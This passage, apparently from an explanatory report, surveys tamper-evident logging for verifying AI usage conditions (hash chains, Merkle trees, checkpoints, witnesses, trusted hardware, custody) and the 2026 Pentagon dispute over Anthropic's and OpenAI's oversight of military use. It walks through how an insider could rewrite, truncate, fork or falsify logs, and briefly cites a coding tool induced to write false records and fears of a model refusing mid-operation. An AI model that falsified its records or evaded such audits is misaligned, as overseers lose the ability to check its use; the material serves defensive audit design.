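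Publishing the summaries is the main running cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one summary for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices, so the amounts are only illustrative. If the agency logged one entry for each of its 10 million requests, it would pay about $230 a month on the cheaper network.

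If the agency used agents and every request led to 100 tool calls, it would log a billion entries a month. They would take up about 512 gigabytes, and publishing the summaries would cost about $23,000. The agency could cut that to $2,300 by publishing one summary per 1,000 entries. Larger batches give an intruder longer to alter recent entries before their summary is public, but at this volume 1,000 entries would accumulate in under three seconds.

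The rate would be a harder problem. A billion entries a month is about 390 a second, more than Beshane's prototype could force onto the disk one at a time. The agency could split the entries among several logs, but unless the verifier knew how many logs existed, a whole log could disappear unnoticed. Many databases instead force entries onto the disk in groups, so they wait for the disk only once per group.

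Even a recorder that can keep up logs only the calls that pass through it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act specifies few of these details. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but it mostly prescribes what the log is for, not which fields it must contain. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and to monitoring by the operator, which the Act calls the *deployer*. The Act defines the "provider" as whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name, so the provider may not be the company that supplies the underlying model.

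Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item is close to the approval field that condition (b) requires. Logs for other high-risk systems might satisfy Article 12 without recording approvals.

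Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Each party must keep only the logs it controls. The agency would keep the gateway's log and the provider would keep the model server's, and neither article requires anyone to combine the two.

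This division can cause trouble for a firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's model. The firm is responsible for meeting Article 12 but depends on the model's supplier for technical information, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Organisations may also struggle with their own part of the record. Most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

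None of these provisions requires tamper evidence, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection. The logging duties would therefore allow a company to keep its log in a file that it can edit freely. Fines for giving the authorities false information discourage falsifying the log, but an authority first has to discover that the information is false.

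The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the logging duties without changing their content. They now apply from December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and migration management, and from August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the agency's system counted as high-risk and was already in use, it might therefore have no logging duty under the Act until August 2030. An agency that used the model only to draft routine letters would probably never have one.

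Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but as of May 2026 ISO had no finished standard for the logging that Article 12 requires. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and the European prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, were still drafts. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law together. Bindschaedler and colleagues also mention a draft log format for AI agents at the IETF, which develops internet standards. The format includes a hash chain, but signatures are optional.

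## Making changes to the log detectable

By the time a verifier reads the agency's March log in April, someone may have changed it. An insider is most likely to do this, because the agency runs the gateway and stores its log. Cryptographers have developed several layers of protection, each of which blocks an attack that the earlier ones don't.

One attempted change can be used to test all of them. On 14 March, an official uses the model to find out where the councillor has been that week, and the gateway stores the request as entry 4,500,000. On 20 March, when the log has 6.5 million entries, an administrator wants to replace that entry with a harmless one.

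### Hash chains

In an ordinary file, the administrator could edit one line and leave no trace. In a *hash chain*, like the one in Nakrani's library, each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. If the administrator changes entry 4,500,000, its hash changes. Each hash is an input to the next, so every later hash changes too, and the stored hashes no longer match the entries.

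Anyone who has kept the last hash can therefore detect a change to any earlier entry. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves this by working backwards from that hash. If two logs of equal length differ somewhere but end in the same hash, then at some step two different inputs must have produced the same output. With a good hash function, such a pair is infeasible to find.

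Nakrani warns that an administrator who changes an entry can recompute the rest of the chain if nobody outside has kept the latest hash, because the hash function needs no key. Nakrani measured 1.21 seconds to check a chain of 100,000 entries. At that speed, recomputing the two million hashes after entry 4,500,000 would take about 24 seconds.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because the remaining hashes are still correct. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026), a design for filtering what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen, acknowledges this limit in its audit log. The log's hash chain detects changes to the remaining entries, but not the loss of the latest ones.

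The gateway could also sign each hash with a secret key. This would prevent undetected changes by someone who can write to the storage but does not have the key, though not by the administrator, who can probably read the key on the gateway.

### Erasing old keys

With *forward security*, the recorder changes its key after every entry and erases the old one, so an intruder who later steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries.

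Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe such a design. The recorder shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a *message authentication code*, a short tag that nobody can produce without the key, over the latest hash in the chain. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash:

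Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards. If the administrator first gains access to the recorder on 20 March, they find only the key for the next entry. They can rewrite entry 4,500,000 and recompute the chain, but they cannot produce the matching tags. The trusted machine stores A₀, so it can derive every key and will detect the first wrong tag.

Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder can derive all the later keys. The intruder can also delete entries, although the trusted machine will notice when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion requires write-once storage, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. They also note that a recorder with a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine could simply send it each entry immediately.

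An intruder might instead delete the whole file and claim that logging never started, so the recorder registers each new log with the trusted machine. It also writes a closing entry at the end of the log, then erases the last key. An intruder who cuts the log short cannot produce a valid closing entry at the earlier point, because the key for that position has been erased.

A log still in use has no closing entry, so if the tags are stored beside the entries, an intruder can delete the latest entries and present an older tag as the current one. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes Nitro, a Linux logging system that prevents this. Nitro keeps one running tag that covers all entries so far and overwrites it with each new entry. It occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the tag to help auditors locate any damage. An intruder who wants to hide the last hundred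 entries needs the tag from before them, but can't recover the overwritten tag or decrypt the saved copy.

With shared keys, anyone who can check the tags can also forge them. If the provider held A₀ and accused the agency of a breach, the agency could reply that the provider had written the entry itself. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that a verifier can check log entries without the key needed to forge them.

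All these methods assume that the recorder worked correctly until the break-in. An agency that planned from the start to falsify its log could modify the software to copy each key before erasing it.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) treats whoever keeps the log as untrusted from the first entry, and requires regular proofs that entries have only been added, not changed or removed.

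With a hash chain, such proofs are long. To show that entry 4,500,000 belongs to a log of 10 million entries, the agency would have to send at least one hash for each of the 5.5 million later entries. At 32 bytes per hash, that comes to 176 megabytes.

A *Merkle tree* shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. The bottom row contains the hash of each entry, and each hash in the rows above combines two neighbours from the row below, until one hash remains, the *root*. Like the last hash of a chain, the root depends on every entry, but it is only a few steps from any one of them.

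An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For example, to check entry 3 in a log of eight entries, a verifier computes the hash of entry 3 and receives three others: the hash of entry 4, the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The verifier combines the hashes of entries 3 and 4 to get the hash that covers both. Combining this with the hash for entries 1 and 2 gives the hash for entries 1 to 4, and combining that with the hash for entries 5 to 8 gives the root. If the result matches the root the verifier already has, entry 3 is in the log.

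Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. The agency's log has ten million entries, which is between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so a proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of 80 million events, for which a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the verifier has an old root for entries 1 to 3 and a new root for entries 1 to 7. The agency sends five hashes, which cover entries 1 and 2, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6, and entry 7. The verifier recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both results match the roots it already has, the first three entries are the same in both versions, and the verifier has confirmed this without reading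 them.

A verifier who has a root from 15 March can catch the administrator, because after the replacement on 20 March the agency cannot produce a valid consistency proof from that root to any later root.

Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to the entries and include summaries of those labels in the hashes higher up the tree. A verifier checking condition (b) could then request every entry labelled "outgoing email" and receive them with a proof that none is missing. This works only if the recorder labels each entry correctly. The same technique lets a custodian delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others, which would help an agency that must not keep citizens' data indefinitely.

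In a mailing-list post, *Auditable logs?*, Nordberg (2014) points out that Certificate Transparency relies on these trees. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A tree alone prevents no attack that a hash chain allows, because the administrator could rebuild the whole tree in minutes. Its advantage is that outsiders can check the log often, with little storage and without downloading it.

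### Checkpoints outside the agency

A *checkpoint* is a short signed summary of the whole log at one moment, held outside the operator's reach so that outsiders can compare a rebuilt log with it. It contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The root reveals any change to earlier entries, and the number of entries reveals whether someone has cut the log short. A checkpoint offers no protection if the agency can recall and replace it, so the choice of custodian matters.

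Somebody who controls the recorder can rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint without contradicting any checkpoint. If checkpoints are ten minutes apart, that is up to about 2,300 entries at the agency's average rate of 10 million requests a month. If all the requests arrived during working hours, the figure would be closer to 9,600. If the agency used agents and logged a billion entries a month, it would be about 231,000 on average.

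Shortening the interval between checkpoints adds little data. If a checkpoint is 200 bytes, sending one every minute adds less than 9 megabytes a month and reduces the average exposure to about 230 entries. The gateway could also hold each answer until an outsider has confirmed its entry. No released answer would then be exposed, but the agency's AI service would stop whenever the outsider's server did.

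The agency could stop sending checkpoints while it rewrites part of the log. The verifier should therefore set a schedule for checkpoints and investigate any gap, although a late checkpoint may only be the result of a network failure.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each recorder also regularly store the current hash of another recorder's chain in its own log. If the agency's gateway and authorisation server did this for each other, the administrator would have to falsify both logs to hide a change. This helps most when different people control the two machines.

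### Equivocation and witnesses

Checkpoints leave open a subtler attack called *equivocation*, in which the operator shows different versions of one log to different parties.

Suppose the agency starts a second version of its log on 14 March. It shows the provider the first version, which includes the searches for the councillor, because the provider processed those searches and would notice if they were missing. It shows the regulator the second version, which leaves them out. Each version has its own signed checkpoints and valid consistency proofs, so neither party finds anything wrong.

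Kao uses "non-equivocation" to mean that two different logs cannot end in the same hash. This does not prevent the agency from showing two versions of the log to different recipients, because the versions end in different hashes and no recipient sees both.

The provider and the regulator can expose the trick by comparing checkpoints. If two signed checkpoints have the same number of entries but different roots, the agency's signatures prove that it kept two versions of the log. If the numbers differ, they can demand a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which the agency can't produce.

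Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who receives a checkpoint to pass it on to auditors, who exchange the checkpoints they receive. Not every auditor has to check every checkpoint, as long as at least one honest auditor checks each one. Alternatively, the operator can publish its checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones.

*Witnesses* make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that keeps the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the agency presents a new checkpoint, the witness checks the consistency proof between the two and signs the new one only if the proof is valid. The witness stores no log entries and learns nothing about the citizens in them. The verifier accepts only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed.

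The number of signatures the verifier requires determines how many dishonest witnesses the agency would need to get two conflicting versions of the log accepted. If the verifier requires signatures from k of n witnesses, the two versions need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses, the agency would need one dishonest witness if the verifier required three signatures, and three if it required four. However, requiring four would prevent the log from getting a valid checkpoint whenever two witnesses were offline.

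Witnesses cannot tell whether the version of the log they all signed is accurate. They also need to be independent in practice, since five witnesses run by one contractor provide no more assurance than one.

### The SCITT standard

A common format would let the agency, the provider and the regulator check the same proofs with different software. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set out such a format in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), generalises Certificate Transparency. Its examples concern software supply chains, but its designers intend it for other fields too.

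SCITT has three main components:

- A *signed statement* is a claim about some item, signed by the *issuer* that makes it.
- A *transparency service* keeps an append-only log of signed statements.
- A *receipt* is the service's signed proof that its log contains a particular statement.

To register a statement, the service checks the issuer's signature and applies its registration policy, the set of rules for what it accepts. It then adds the statement to its log and returns the receipt, which anyone can check without contacting the service. The service must also record the policy in the log, so an auditor can find out which rules applied on a given day and repeat the checks.

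The agency could act as the issuer and register each log entry as a statement. To keep citizens' data private, it could register only the hash of each entry, which SCITT allows for large or sensitive material. Registering one checkpoint every ten minutes instead of every entry would reduce 10 million statements a month to about 4,300. The agency could also register the same statement with several services to get several independent receipts.

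Birkholz and colleagues warn that statements may not enter the log in the order their issuers made them. Condition (b) requires the approval to come before the email, but if the agency registers both afterwards, their positions in the log do not show which came first. The tool software could instead wait for the approval's receipt before sending the email, and include that receipt in the email's own entry.

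The standard requires that a service never show conflicting versions of its log, but does not specify how to ensure this. Services may use trusted hardware, agreement among several machines or cryptographic evidence. They must offer inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. Without consistency proofs, an auditor may have to replay the whole log to confirm that nothing has changed, so a verifier choosing a service should ask for them.

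Even an append-only log can legitimately lose entries. If someone steals the key a service uses to sign receipts, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. Issuers should therefore keep their own copies of what they registered.

### Protecting the recorder with hardware

The methods described so far protect entries after the recorder writes them, but the agency still controls the recorder and its keys. Special hardware can limit that control.

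A *hardware security module* is a separate device that stores a key and signs data without releasing the key. The administrator therefore cannot copy the key and sign a rewritten log on another computer. But while the administrator controls the gateway, they can still send the module false entries to sign.

A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated area of a processor whose memory the rest of the computer, including its operating system, is not supposed to read or change. Running the recorder there protects its keys and code from an administrator. Two research systems, SGX-Log and Custos, use Intel's version of this technology to protect logs.

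The verifier also needs to know that the isolated area is running the right software. *Attestation* provides a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine is running. The processor computes a hash of the recorder's code and signs it with a built-in key. The verifier then compares the hash with that of a version it has inspected. If the administrator has replaced the recorder with one that copies keys or omits certain requests, the hashes differ. Attestation does not detect flaws in the inspected version or requests that reach the model by another route.

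Other devices protect the stored entries. Zhao and colleagues note that software such as Nitro can reveal that somebody wiped a disk but cannot prevent it. HardLog and OmniLog send entries to a separate circuit board as events occur, and the monitored computer cannot rewrite them there.

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. Some have deduced secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing, and chip makers have issued updates against many of these attacks. In 2025, several teams attacked server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory, and some recovered keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could run altered software and still present an attestation for the genuine version. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks.

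These attacks matter especially for usage conditions because the suspect may own the machine. An agency with the gateway in its own server room has all the physical access it needs, but it would need help from someone on site if the gateway ran in another company's data centre. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when the operator cannot reach the hardware, and a verifier should not rely on it alone when the operator can.

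Checkpoints held by outside parties limit the damage from a compromised processor. An agency that extracts the attestation key in June can falsify entries from then on, but it cannot change the March entries without contradicting those checkpoints. As Crosby and Wallach argue, a scheme that requires the log's keeper to prove its honesty rests on simpler assumptions than one that depends on hardware resisting tampering by its owner.

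### What the protection costs

Nakrani's hash chain added an entry in 22 microseconds when the log had 10,000 entries and in 39 when it had 100,000. Adding an unprotected entry took 0.24 microseconds. Crosby and Wallach's Merkle tree handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core with a new signature after each event, and 10,500 when other machines computed the signatures. At those speeds, the agency would need the following processor time each month:

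| Method | 10 million entries | 1 billion entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, at 39 microseconds an entry | 6.5 minutes | 11 hours |
| Merkle tree with a signature for each entry | 95 minutes | 6.6 days |
| Merkle tree, signatures computed elsewhere | 16 minutes | 26 hours |

Even the slowest method would occupy one core for less than a quarter of the month. The Merkle tree figures date from 2009, so current hardware would probably be faster. Signing only the checkpoints would remove most of the signing work. The table excludes the time needed to force entries onto disk, which was the bottleneck in Beshane's prototype.

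A log of everything that happens inside a computer is much harder to protect. Nitro records *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. These calls could show the verifier that the administrator replaced the gateway software or edited the log file, but a busy server makes far more of them than the agency makes requests to the model.

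Ordinary loggers queue system calls and write them to disk later. An intruder who gains full control of the machine can edit the queue before it reaches the disk, which Zhao and colleagues call a race condition attack. Nitro computes its tag inside the core of the operating system as the event occurs and then changes the key, so the keys that protected the record of the break-in no longer exist by the time the intruder has control.

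Nitro gives each processor core its own key and tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. On a 36-core machine, this requires about 1.2 kilobytes of secret data. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored 3.2 megabytes of keys in advance, which gave side-channel attacks more secret data to target. Nitro also encodes entries compactly, averaging 24 bytes per entry in a simulation of a mail server, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

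Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with QuickLog2, the fastest earlier tamper-evident system, in seven stress tests. QuickLog2 lost 31 to 98 percent of the log data because the standard Linux logger it relies on discards entries under heavy load. Nitro lost 0 to 2.2 percent. Its overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of existing systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower with everyday programs such as a web browser. The developers chose settings that kept average overhead in the stress tests below 32 percent of the programs' own processor time.

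Adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection, raised data loss from at most 5 percent to between 10 and 52 percent. Much of Nitro's advantage therefore comes from designing the logging and the cryptography together. Nitro's developers ran these tests themselves, though they repeated each one 30 times and published the code.

Even a 2 percent loss can be a problem for a verifier. If a system drops an entry after including it in the running tag, the tag no longer matches the log, and an auditor may be unable to tell whether overload or tampering caused the mismatch. NoDrop, which uses features of Intel processors to isolate the log, guarantees that it loses no entries, but its overhead was on average more than ten times Nitro's.

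A faster variant, Nitro-R, drops repeated events before it computes the tag, by default when the same event recurs within a second. The repeats may add little for a security investigator, but if a usage condition requires approval for every outgoing email, a dropped repeat could be a second email sent without approval. Zhao and colleagues recommend the version without this filter for government facilities.

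### False entries

Suppose that on 13 March the administrator alters the chat program. The program now replaces any question about the councillor with one about office opening hours before the text reaches the gateway's recorder, and sends the real question to the model over a separate connection. The official searches for the councillor on 14 March, and entry 4,500,000 is already false when the recorder writes it.

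This entry would pass the hash-chain check, like the false records that Dai and colleagues made a coding tool write. The other protections would not expose it either. The Merkle tree includes it, and the witnesses sign the checkpoint that covers it. The administrator altered a different program, so attestation still confirms that the recorder is running the approved code. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. An honest official who later discovers the error can add a correction, but the false entry remains in the log with valid proofs. Without a correction, the verifier would need evidence from outside the recorder to find the false entry, such as the provider's own record of the question that reached the model.

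## Who holds the log and who can read it

The value of a log also depends on who controls it, because a hash or signature doesn't help a verifier who cannot obtain the entry it protects. For example, the provider's own record could expose the false entry of 14 March only if the provider kept the request and will show it to the verifier.

### Four powers over a log

Control of a log breaks down into four powers, which different parties can hold:

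- *Writing entries.* The writer can record something false or leave something out.
- *Storing entries.* The custodian can delete them or refuse to hand them over.
- *Holding the decryption keys.* Only the keyholder can read encrypted entries. A keyholder who destroys the key makes the content unreadable to everyone, which has the same effect as deleting it.
- *Ordering an inspection.* Whoever has this power decides when somebody opens the log, which entries they read and who sees the results.

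An agency that runs the gateway, stores the log on its own disks and is not subject to inspection has all four. Moving the storage to an outside company may change little. If that company needs the agency's consent to release entries, the agency still decides what the verifier sees.

Encryption can keep the party that stores the log from reading it. As in the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the gateway encrypts each text with a different key. It then encrypts that key with the keyholder's public key, sends the encrypted text and encrypted key to the custodian, and erases the original key. Reading the custodian's copy then requires both the custodian, which has the file, and the keyholder, which can decrypt it. The agency can still keep a readable copy for its own work.

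The gateway could send the custodian nonsense, though, and nobody would notice until an inspection. To catch this sooner, the keyholder can open a random sample every month and check that each text is readable and matches its logged hash. If 1 percent of the stored texts were nonsense, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the agency had spoiled only 20 of its 10 million entries, the chance would be about 0.06 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal a recorder that fails often, but it would probably miss a few deliberately spoiled entries.

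### Choosing a custodian

| Custodian of the content | Conflict of interest | Confidentiality cost | What collusion would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | It holds the evidence about itself | None beyond normal use | It can destroy content without help, and can alter it unnoticed if the holder of the checkpoints cooperates |
| Provider | A breach may cost it a customer and expose its own failures | A company keeps what citizens told the agency | Provider and operator could delete the same entries from both their records |
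| Paid third party | It wants to keep its client | One more organisation can leak the content | Custodian and operator could destroy content and call it an accident |
| Regulator | It may answer to the same government as the agency | The state gains a second copy of citizens' data | Regulator and agency could keep a breach from the public |
| Several parties with split keys | Each holder has its own | Low until enough holders agree to open an entry | Enough holders could read everything in secret, or block every inspection |

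A provider might also invent a breach to get out of an unprofitable contract. To prevent this, the agency's gateway can sign each request and the provider can sign each answer, so that neither can later fabricate an exchange that the other took no part in.

A paid custodian faces the same pressure to please its client as a paid auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The following year, as regulators began to investigate Enron, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. The pressure is weaker if the verifier chooses the custodian and the operator pays a fixed fee but cannot dismiss the custodian. Somebody else should hold the checkpoints, because a custodian that held both the log's content and its checkpoints could help the agency replace them together.

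A regulator does not depend on the agency for fees, but giving it a full copy of the log would be dangerous. Many of the agency's requests name citizens, so a searchable archive of those requests would be useful for the tracking that condition (c) forbids.

Splitting the key reduces this danger. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Take a random line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

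f(x) = 7 + 5x,

and give the holders its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work back to 7. One holder alone cannot, because lines through a single point can have any value at x = 0. To require k holders instead of two, the method uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing at all. They can also let the holders decrypt an entry together without ever assembling the key in one place.

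If any k of n holders can open an entry, k dishonest holders who also obtain the stored files can read everything. Any n − k + 1 holders can block an inspection by refusing to help. With two of three, each kind of misconduct takes two people. With four of five, secret reading takes four people but blocking takes only two, so an agency that held one of the five shares could block every inspection with one ally. The agency should preferably hold no share.

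### Keeping the content at the agency

The agency can avoid most of the loss of confidentiality by keeping the content itself and giving an outsider only checkpoints, the signed summaries that expose a rewritten log. The outsider stores a few megabytes a month and learns nothing about citizens. This is probably the least burdensome arrangement that gives a verifier any protection, but the agency can still easily evade verification.

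Suppose the verifier asks in April for entry 4,500,000. If the agency produces an altered text, it will not match the checkpoint. But the agency could instead say that a disk failure destroyed the text. The checkpoint proves that the log had an entry in that position, but it doesn't reveal the entry's account, time or content. The agency could even withhold the whole log.

The outsider can narrow this gap by also storing a hash and the metadata for each entry, which takes about 100 bytes per entry, or 1 gigabyte a month. The verifier can then choose entries by account or time and see which ones the agency has failed to produce. Recovering the missing text would still require a second copy.

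Without a second copy, the verifier needs a rule for content that the agency cannot or will not produce. Ordinary court rules may be too lenient because they can require proof of intent, which a verifier can rarely provide. US federal courts, for example, may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if they find that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

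The contract can instead follow Arizona's approach to missing interlock records and treat failure to produce a requested text by a deadline as a breach in itself. The penalty would be at least as heavy as the one for the worst violation the text could have shown. It should apply whether the agency destroyed the text or is withholding it, because the verifier can't tell which happened. The agency also could not claim full compliance for that month, because the missing entry would be undecidable in Zhao's terms.

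Such a rule would be harsh on an agency whose disk really failed, so the contract could excuse a small number of losses if the agency reports them when they happen, before it knows which entries the verifier wants. Suppose accidents destroy 100 of the 10 million entries in a month. The chance that a particular entry is among them is 1 in 100,000, so an accident is an unlikely explanation if the agency reports a loss only after the verifier asks for that entry. The verifier can also ask for the neighbouring entries, because a failed disk usually destroys a whole block.

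A government operator might claim that secrecy prevents it from producing the text at all, so the parties should agree in advance on an inspector with the necessary security clearance.

### Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

In 2026, a dispute between the US Department of Defense and its AI suppliers made two custody arrangements public. The department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to The Intercept's news report *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Intercept based the report on more than 400 pages of documents it obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic's model, Claude, also ran on the department's classified networks as part of software from the contractor Palantir.

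Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's model for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which excluded it from defence contracts.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that once Claude runs in the department's classified environments, the company has "no visibility into how it is used". Anthropic cannot operate or consult any classifier or other monitoring system there, so it can influence a model only before deployment. If this is accurate, the department and its contractors held all four powers over any log of Claude's use.

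Under that arrangement, the department's staff and anyone they chose to tell could learn of a breach. Anthropic had written the conditions but could not verify that the department followed them. The Intercept reports that Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He replied that he did not know. Anthropic sometimes heard of plans in other ways. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, mentions evidence that the company had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms.

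Anthropic had reason to stress its lack of access, because the department accused it of seeking control over military operations. But the government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This makes Anthropic's account of its control more credible but does not directly confirm how little the company could see.

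### OpenAI's claim to "independently verify"

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a public defence of the deal, lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The department can use the models only through the cloud. OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden, and has security-cleared staff working on the project. OpenAI argues that this setup will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

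OpenAI had the opposite incentive from Anthropic, since it wanted to reassure critics that it could see enough. Its arrangement does give the provider more evidence, because every request has to reach a system that OpenAI operates. If OpenAI keeps the requests and answers, they could help with each red line as follows:

| Red line | What OpenAI's records could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
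| Mass domestic surveillance | Requests that name or profile Americans | The purpose of a request, and any analysis done with other software |
| Directing autonomous weapons | Requests to select targets, and the answers | What a weapon or its crew did with an answer |
| High-stakes automated decisions | The model's recommendation | Whether a person reviewed it before it took effect |

To prevent use in autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies less on records than on keeping the model in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not allow. This rules out a drone that carries the model on board. The argument is less convincing for a system that sends sensor data to the cloud and acts on the reply. For that kind of system, OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and the contract.

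OpenAI's post does not mention a log, a retention period or an outside inspector. A classifier that checks each request without keeping a record may stop a violation, but it leaves no evidence to examine later.

OpenAI could verify what happened "independently" in the sense that it would not have to rely on the department's account. But it is not an independent custodian, because it has a stake in the result. A finding that the department had crossed a red line could end a valuable contract and would embarrass OpenAI, which had publicly ruled this out. OpenAI's staff also depend on the government for their clearances and cannot publish classified findings. The arrangement could therefore reveal a violation to OpenAI, and perhaps to a court sitting in private, but the public would have to rely on the company's assurance.

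The published contracts also don't settle what OpenAI may see. The terms that OpenAI quotes cover lawful use, weapons and surveillance, but not logs or access to them. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained an amended contract dated 27 February with a section called "System Oversight". That section is a likely place for any right to inspect records, but the government redacted all of it. A readable clause lets OpenAI place engineers in military units to help staff use the system, which might give the engineers some informal knowledge of how the military uses it.

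The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one. The 2025 contracts with all four companies contain a clause on sharing information. The Intercept describes it as covering briefings, test data and feedback on strategy, none of which is a record of individual requests.

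OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. Tillipman doubts that even this remedy is always available. She cites a report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. She also notes that when a model reaches the military through another company's platform, the developer's rights may depend on a separate agreement with that company. A developer that wants access to logs would then also need to get it from the platform's owner.

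### The Pentagon's objection to vendor oversight

The department believed Anthropic's limits would give a private company an "operational veto" over the armed forces. According to Steptoe, its officials feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. In a post quoted by the radio station WFMD, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that the military "needs full access" to any model in its sensitive systems. Hegseth had told the department in January 2026 to use models without usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications.

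Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, finds it worrying that companies make decisions in warfare that belong to the state. She was commenting in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) on a contract clause about refusals, which both parties say was a rejected draft.

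The objection applies mainly to a vendor that can stop the system. A custodian that stores records and reads them after an operation cannot interrupt the operation. According to its brief, Anthropic offered contract language that disclaimed any operational veto. The objection applies more to OpenAI's arrangement, because its classifiers can block requests as well as detect violations. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the classifiers blocked a use that the contract's "all lawful purposes" clause allows, and the published text does not resolve this.

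Secrecy is a separate and stronger argument against giving the log to a vendor, because requests from a military headquarters could reveal targets, sources and plans. An outside custodian could hold encrypted copies that it cannot read, with the keys split among cleared inspectors such as the department's inspector general and the intelligence committees of Congress. None of these bodies is fully independent. President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general in January 2025, and the majority on a committee may belong to the president's party. If opening an entry required two of these bodies, neither could read the log alone, but either could block an inspection.

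### The litigation over Anthropic's designation

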